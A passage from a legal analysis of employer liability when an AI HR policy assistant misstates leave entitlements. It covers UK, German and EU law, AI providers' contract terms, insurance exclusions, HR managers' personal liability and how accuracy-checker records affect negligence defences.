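### The United Kingdom

British employees can't normally sign away their statutory employment rights. An employee who gives birth can take up to 52 weeks' maternity leave, however long she has worked for the employer, though statutory maternity pay has its own conditions and doesn't last the full year. If the assistant told her she could take only 6 weeks off, it would understate her right to leave, even if the company did offer 6 weeks of extra pay.

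Company benefits depend on the contract, which can include parts of a handbook. In *Keeley v Fosroc International* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a handbook's enhanced redundancy pay was contractual. The court gave weight to the word "entitled" and to the importance of redundancy pay to employees. A handbook stating that staff are entitled to 6 weeks' paid leave could therefore bind a British employer to 6 weeks, but it wouldn't bind the employer to the 16 weeks the assistant stated.

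The employee might still have a claim for negligent misstatement, the English equivalent of the claim in *Moffatt*. In *Lennon v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2004), a police officer who was moving to another force asked a personnel officer for help with the transfer. She led him to believe that a gap between the two jobs wouldn't affect his housing allowance, but he lost it. The Court of Appeal held the police liable because she had taken responsibility for advising him and he had relied on her.

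An employer that introduces an assistant as the place to get answers about leave may take on a similar responsibility. The case for liability would be stronger if the employee had given their start date and asked about their own leave, and weaker if the assistant had given general information and told them to confirm it with HR. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, an English employer can use a disclaimer to exclude liability for financial loss caused by negligence only if the disclaimer is reasonable.

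British employers don't have a general duty to protect employees' finances. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Crossley v Faithful & Gould* (2004), in which an employee had resigned without realising he would lose valuable disability benefits. But the House of Lords had already recognised a narrower duty in *Scally v Southern Health and Social Services Board* (1991). Doctors in Northern Ireland had missed the chance to buy extra pension years on favourable terms because their employers hadn't told them about it. The court held that an employer must take reasonable steps to publicise a valuable contractual right if employees have to act to obtain it, didn't negotiate it themselves and can't be expected to know about it.

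If the handbook gives parents extra leave only when they apply 8 weeks in advance, an employer might meet its duty to make that right known by publicising the rule properly. An assistant that tells an employee 4 weeks is enough could undo that work. The employee could then argue that the employer failed in that duty and also gave careless advice.

British law may also protect an employee who has already been overpaid. In *Avon County Council v Howlett* (1983), the council had overpaid a teacher during sick leave and led him to believe the money was his. The Court of Appeal refused to let the council recover any of it, though he had spent only part. Courts now more often reduce the repayment by the amount the person has spent in good faith, so an employee paid for 16 weeks instead of 6 might still have to return some of the money.

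### Germany

German parents can generally take leave until their child's third birthday, however long they have worked for their employer, and the employer can't restrict this by contract. The state pays parental allowance, and any additional parental pay comes from the employer. If an employee asked how much leave they could take and the assistant answered "6 weeks", the answer would be badly wrong even if the employer paid for only 6 weeks, because the employee would still have the statutory right to the full leave.

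An employer can bind itself to additional pay through a general promise to its workforce, which German lawyers call a *Gesamtzusage*. Employees don't have to accept such a promise expressly. A handbook offering 6 paid weeks to everyone with less than 12 months' service could qualify. A single answer of "16 weeks" from the assistant probably wouldn't, because an employee would normally understand it as an explanation of company policy rather than a new promise to the whole workforce.

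The employer may also have to pay compensation. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2020 that employers have no general duty to look after employees' financial interests, but any information they choose to provide must be correct, clear and complete. The employee in that case lost because the employer hadn't given him any information on the point in dispute, whereas a policy assistant that answers "16 weeks" has provided incorrect information.

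The employee would still have to prove that relying on the answer caused a loss. But unlike in *Moffatt*, once the employee had proved the breach, the employer would generally have to show that it wasn't at fault, so what it did to test and check the assistant could matter a great deal. The Hamm ruling supports treating the answer as the employer's own, but it applied unfair-competition law, and a labour court wouldn't have to follow it.

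EU law strongly protects employees who miss deadlines for taking annual leave. In *Max-Planck-Gesellschaft v Shimizu* (2018), the EU's Court of Justice considered a researcher who had 51 days of unused leave when his contract ended. The court held that an employee doesn't automatically lose statutory leave by failing to request it. For the leave to lapse, the employer must have encouraged the employee to take it and warned, accurately and in good time, that it would otherwise expire. The Federal Labour Court applied this rule in 2019.

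If a German employer's assistant wrongly told an employee that they could carry their statutory leave into the following year without limit, the employer would struggle to prove that it had warned them accurately. The employee would probably keep the leave without having to prove negligence. That protection doesn't automatically extend to extra leave that the company promises, for which the contract can set different rules.

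## Can the employer pass the loss on, and does a checker help its defence?

Under the standard terms of large AI providers, an employer that compensates a misled employee can recover very little from the companies behind the assistant. Insurance may cover more of the loss. A checker can help the employer show that it took reasonable care, but the checker's records can also help the employee.

### What the providers promise

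Suppose the assistant told the employee with 8 months' service that they would get 16 weeks' leave, and the employer had to pay $10,000 for the extra 10 weeks. If the employer bought the assistant from an HR software company, it would normally claim against that company, which would then have to seek the money from the model's developer or the checker's provider. An employer that built its own assistant would claim directly against the developer or the provider.

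The terms at the end of the chain are very similar. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, AWS's customer agreement (updated June 2026) and OpenAI's services agreement (published May 2025).

| Provider | Accuracy | Cap on liability | Customer's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free" | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Evaluate outputs and warn users to check facts |
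| AWS | Services come "as is" | Payments over 12 months for the service that caused the liability | Evaluate outputs and take responsibility for "advice given" |
| OpenAI | No guarantee that content "will be accurate" | Total paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Take sole responsibility for evaluating accuracy |

The customer's duty in the AWS row comes from a separate AWS policy on responsible AI. OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists a version dated 1 January 2026 that still excludes indirect damages. The 12-month cap is also the same, according to ConductAtlas's summary.

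These caps can be much smaller than the loss. An employer that used OpenAI only to run GPT-6 Astra as a judge, on 10,000 three-claim answers a year, would pay about $268 at the prices given earlier. It could recover at most that amount of its $10,000 loss. All three providers also exclude indirect losses, so OpenAI could argue that a payment to an employee is an indirect loss and that it owes nothing.

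The contracts can even require the employer to cover a provider's costs. All three providers promise to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but this doesn't help in a dispute about leave. AWS's customers must cover its losses from third-party claims over their employees' use of the service, so if the misled employee sued AWS, the employer could end up paying AWS's lawyers. OpenAI has a similar requirement for claims related to a customer's own application. Anthropic's is narrower but includes claims related to data the customer supplied, which might cover an outdated handbook. None of the caps limits these payments.

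Courts sometimes refuse to enforce one-sided standard terms between businesses, and German courts are particularly strict. But Anthropic's terms for European customers apply Irish law and require arbitration in Dublin, so a German employer might not get that protection. A large employer would do better to negotiate a higher liability cap, and a minimum catch rate and maximum false-block rate measured on its own labelled questions.

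### What an advertised accuracy figure can support

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for Automated Reasoning checks, but an employer would struggle to enforce that figure because the customer agreement contains a clause replacing all earlier representations. In the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement*, AWS commits to a level of monthly uptime and offers credits if it falls short. An employer could not claim those credits for a checker that was always available but missed a third of wrong answers.

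The employer could instead claim misrepresentation, by showing that the figure was false and that it bought the checker because of the figure. The words "up to" make this difficult, since one favourable test could make the statement literally true. The figure may also measure something other than the share of wrong answers caught. Another AWS announcement refers to accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and a checker could recognise most right answers while missing many wrong ones. In An and colleagues' government-rules test, the checker blocked most right answers, which counts against that accuracy claim, but AWS could reply that nobody had vetted the rules. In England and many US states, a general contract clause replacing earlier statements doesn't block a claim for fraud, though fraud is hard to prove.

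Regulators have acted against accuracy claims without a customer having to sue. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* describes a company that sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95 percent confidence, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

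The 2024 settlement required no payment but imposed obligations on Pieces for five years, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Pieces must either explain what its metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. No court ruled on the figures, and Pieces denies breaking the law (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

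The US Federal Trade Commission brought a closer case in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The Commission alleged that independent testing had found the detector only 53 percent accurate on general content. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. An employer can use these cases to press a vendor for its test set, definitions and false-block rate, but neither case gives the employer compensation.

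An advertised figure is also weak evidence in the employer's own defence. The provider told the employer in its terms to evaluate the output, so an employee could argue that the employer was careless to trust a sales page.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. An assistant launched earlier stays under the old rules unless a later change is substantial enough to make it a new product.

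The Directive compensates only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The $10,000 in leave pay fits none of the three kinds of damage. The preamble confirms that "pure economic loss" should not trigger liability by itself, and lost income counts only if it results from one of the three. The employer can't claim its own loss under the Directive either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. An employer or insurer that compensated an injured person could take over that person's claim if the law or a contract allowed it.

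The outcome could be different if the wrong answer is about safety policy. Suppose an assistant tells a maintenance worker that there's no need to disconnect a machine before cleaning it, and the worker loses a finger. The worker might claim against the assistant's manufacturer. That could be the employer if it built the assistant for its own use, though national law on workplace accidents may bar claims against employers. The providers' liability caps wouldn't apply, because the Directive doesn't let manufacturers limit their liability by contract.

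The worker could also point to the checker. According to the preamble, a court assessing a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, should consider its failure to do so. A lawyer could argue that a runtime checker is this kind of product.

The manufacturer's best argument is that the Directive doesn't treat information as a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. It is still unsettled whether an assistant's wrong answer is defective software or merely wrong information.

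### How the AI Act classes a policy assistant

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest obligations on high-risk systems. In employment, these are systems intended for recruitment, decisions about terms of work, promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating staff. An assistant that only answers policy questions does none of this, so it normally isn't high-risk. The EU has moved to postpone these obligations from August 2026 to December 2027, but this doesn't change the assistant's classification.

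The main rule for such an assistant, in force since August 2026, requires its provider to design it so that employees know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The assistant could count as high-risk if the employer also let it approve or refuse leave requests, because it would then be making decisions about terms of work.

The Act doesn't give a misled employee a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

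### What insurers have done

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so they matter little for lost leave pay. A 2025 exclusion from the US insurer W. R. Berkley is more worrying for employers because it applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, and Berkley wrote it for policies that protect directors, professionals and the people who run benefit plans.

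The most relevant cover may be employee benefits liability insurance, which many US employers add to a general policy. The standard form covers negligent mistakes in telling employees about their benefits, including maternity and family leave. A claim over the "16 weeks" answer could qualify, unless the insurer has added an AI exclusion. The employer would usually still have to pay any benefits it owed.

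Insurers have also begun to sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. In Armilla's example, the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The policy covers a decline in performance, so the employer would still bear the losses from the 5 percent of answers that were wrong before the decline.

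An employer that tells its insurer about a checker needs to keep the checker running. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of a login safeguard, and the customer agreed to give up the policy. An insurer could make the same argument against an employer that claimed to check every answer.

### Can HR managers be personally liable?

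US law can make HR managers personally liable for some violations of employees' rights. *AI tools are putting HR leaders at personal legal risk* (Dunham, 2026) quotes David Miklas, a Florida employment lawyer, who points out that federal laws on wages and on family and medical leave define "employer" broadly enough to include individuals. His examples include a manager who sets up a system to reject certain leave requests automatically, but not one whose assistant gives a wrong answer.

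In *Graziadio v. Culinary Institute of America* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a jury could treat an HR director as an employer under the leave law, because she had controlled the employee's leave and dismissal. That reasoning would apply more clearly to a manager who used the assistant's wrong answer to refuse leave than to one who only chose the assistant. Managers with discretion over a benefit plan face a separate risk, because US benefits law makes fiduciaries personally liable for losses their breaches cause the plan.

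Junior staff are more likely to face discipline than a lawsuit. Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) cites an IBM survey in which 43 percent of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian lawyer, says discipline can be appropriate if a trained employee ignores company policy and passes on AI output without checking it. But discipline is a poor substitute for a better process, since some participants in Ashktorab and colleagues' study repeated false drafts even with the right document on screen.

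### When a checker helps the defence

Evidence of care is a defence only if the claim depends on fault, as a negligence claim does. An employer that owes a binding promise or a statutory minimum must pay however good its checker was. Evidence of care can also reduce damages under the US family-leave law. An employer that violates that law normally owes double the employee's losses, but a court can waive the doubling if the employer acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for believing it was complying.

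The chatbot rulings described earlier give only indirect guidance, because none of them decided whether a runtime checker is enough. Air Canada lost partly because it took too little care, which suggests that testing records could have helped. But the court in Hamm treated Aesthetify's later filter as evidence against the company. US federal courts generally don't allow later safeguards as proof of earlier negligence. The arguments that follow therefore rest on general negligence law.

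In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a test that many US courts still use. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss.

This resembles the calculation an employer makes when it sets a checker's threshold. In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, at $12 per false block and $500 per miss, SelfCheckGPT would prevent $197,000 of harm at a cost of about $16,000, so an employer would have trouble defending a decision to use no checker. Moving from the LLM judge to the logic checker would prevent another $17,500 of harm but cost almost $46,000 in false blocks, so an employer could reasonably decline to switch.

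Showing that few other employers use checkers would not be a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry didn't provide them.

### When the records help the employee

The calculation that justifies a threshold is also evidence that the employer knew some errors would get through. With SelfCheckGPT, it would have expected to show employees 106 wrong answers. The employee's lawyer could argue that the employer chose to let staff lose money to save HR work. The employer could answer that every precaution leaves some risk and that a stricter setting would have withheld thousands of correct answers.

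Courts can punish companies for making this trade-off badly. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages partly because managers knew from crash tests that a car's fuel tank was dangerous and put off inexpensive fixes. That case involved a death and severe burns, so a leave dispute is unlikely to lead to similar damages. An employer would still be wise to count the employee's full loss in its calculation, not just the part it expects to pay.

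Switching the checker off is harder to defend than choosing a lenient threshold. If the employer's tests showed that the checker caught most errors, and a manager disabled it because HR had too many referrals, the employee could argue that the employer knowingly removed a working safeguard. The employer would have a stronger defence if it had measured the false blocks, tried other thresholds and recorded why none was worthwhile. Some contracts penalise customers for disabling safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers lose protection against copyright and similar claims over the model's output if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. That clause doesn't apply to employees' claims, but a lawyer could use it to show what the industry expects.

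An employer may record flags for a few weeks without acting on them, to choose a threshold. This is risky because the log could later show that the checker gave "16 weeks" a very low score and the employee saw the answer anyway. Having someone review the flagged answers each day, and correct the wrong ones before employees act on them, would reduce both the harm and the legal risk.

The employer should keep the logs, because it might need them to prove that an answer included the right condition, as Bunq did in its dispute with a customer. Along with each answer, the employer should record the source text, the handbook version, the score and the threshold. A log of the answers alone would prove that the assistant had promised 16 weeks without showing what the employer had done to prevent it.
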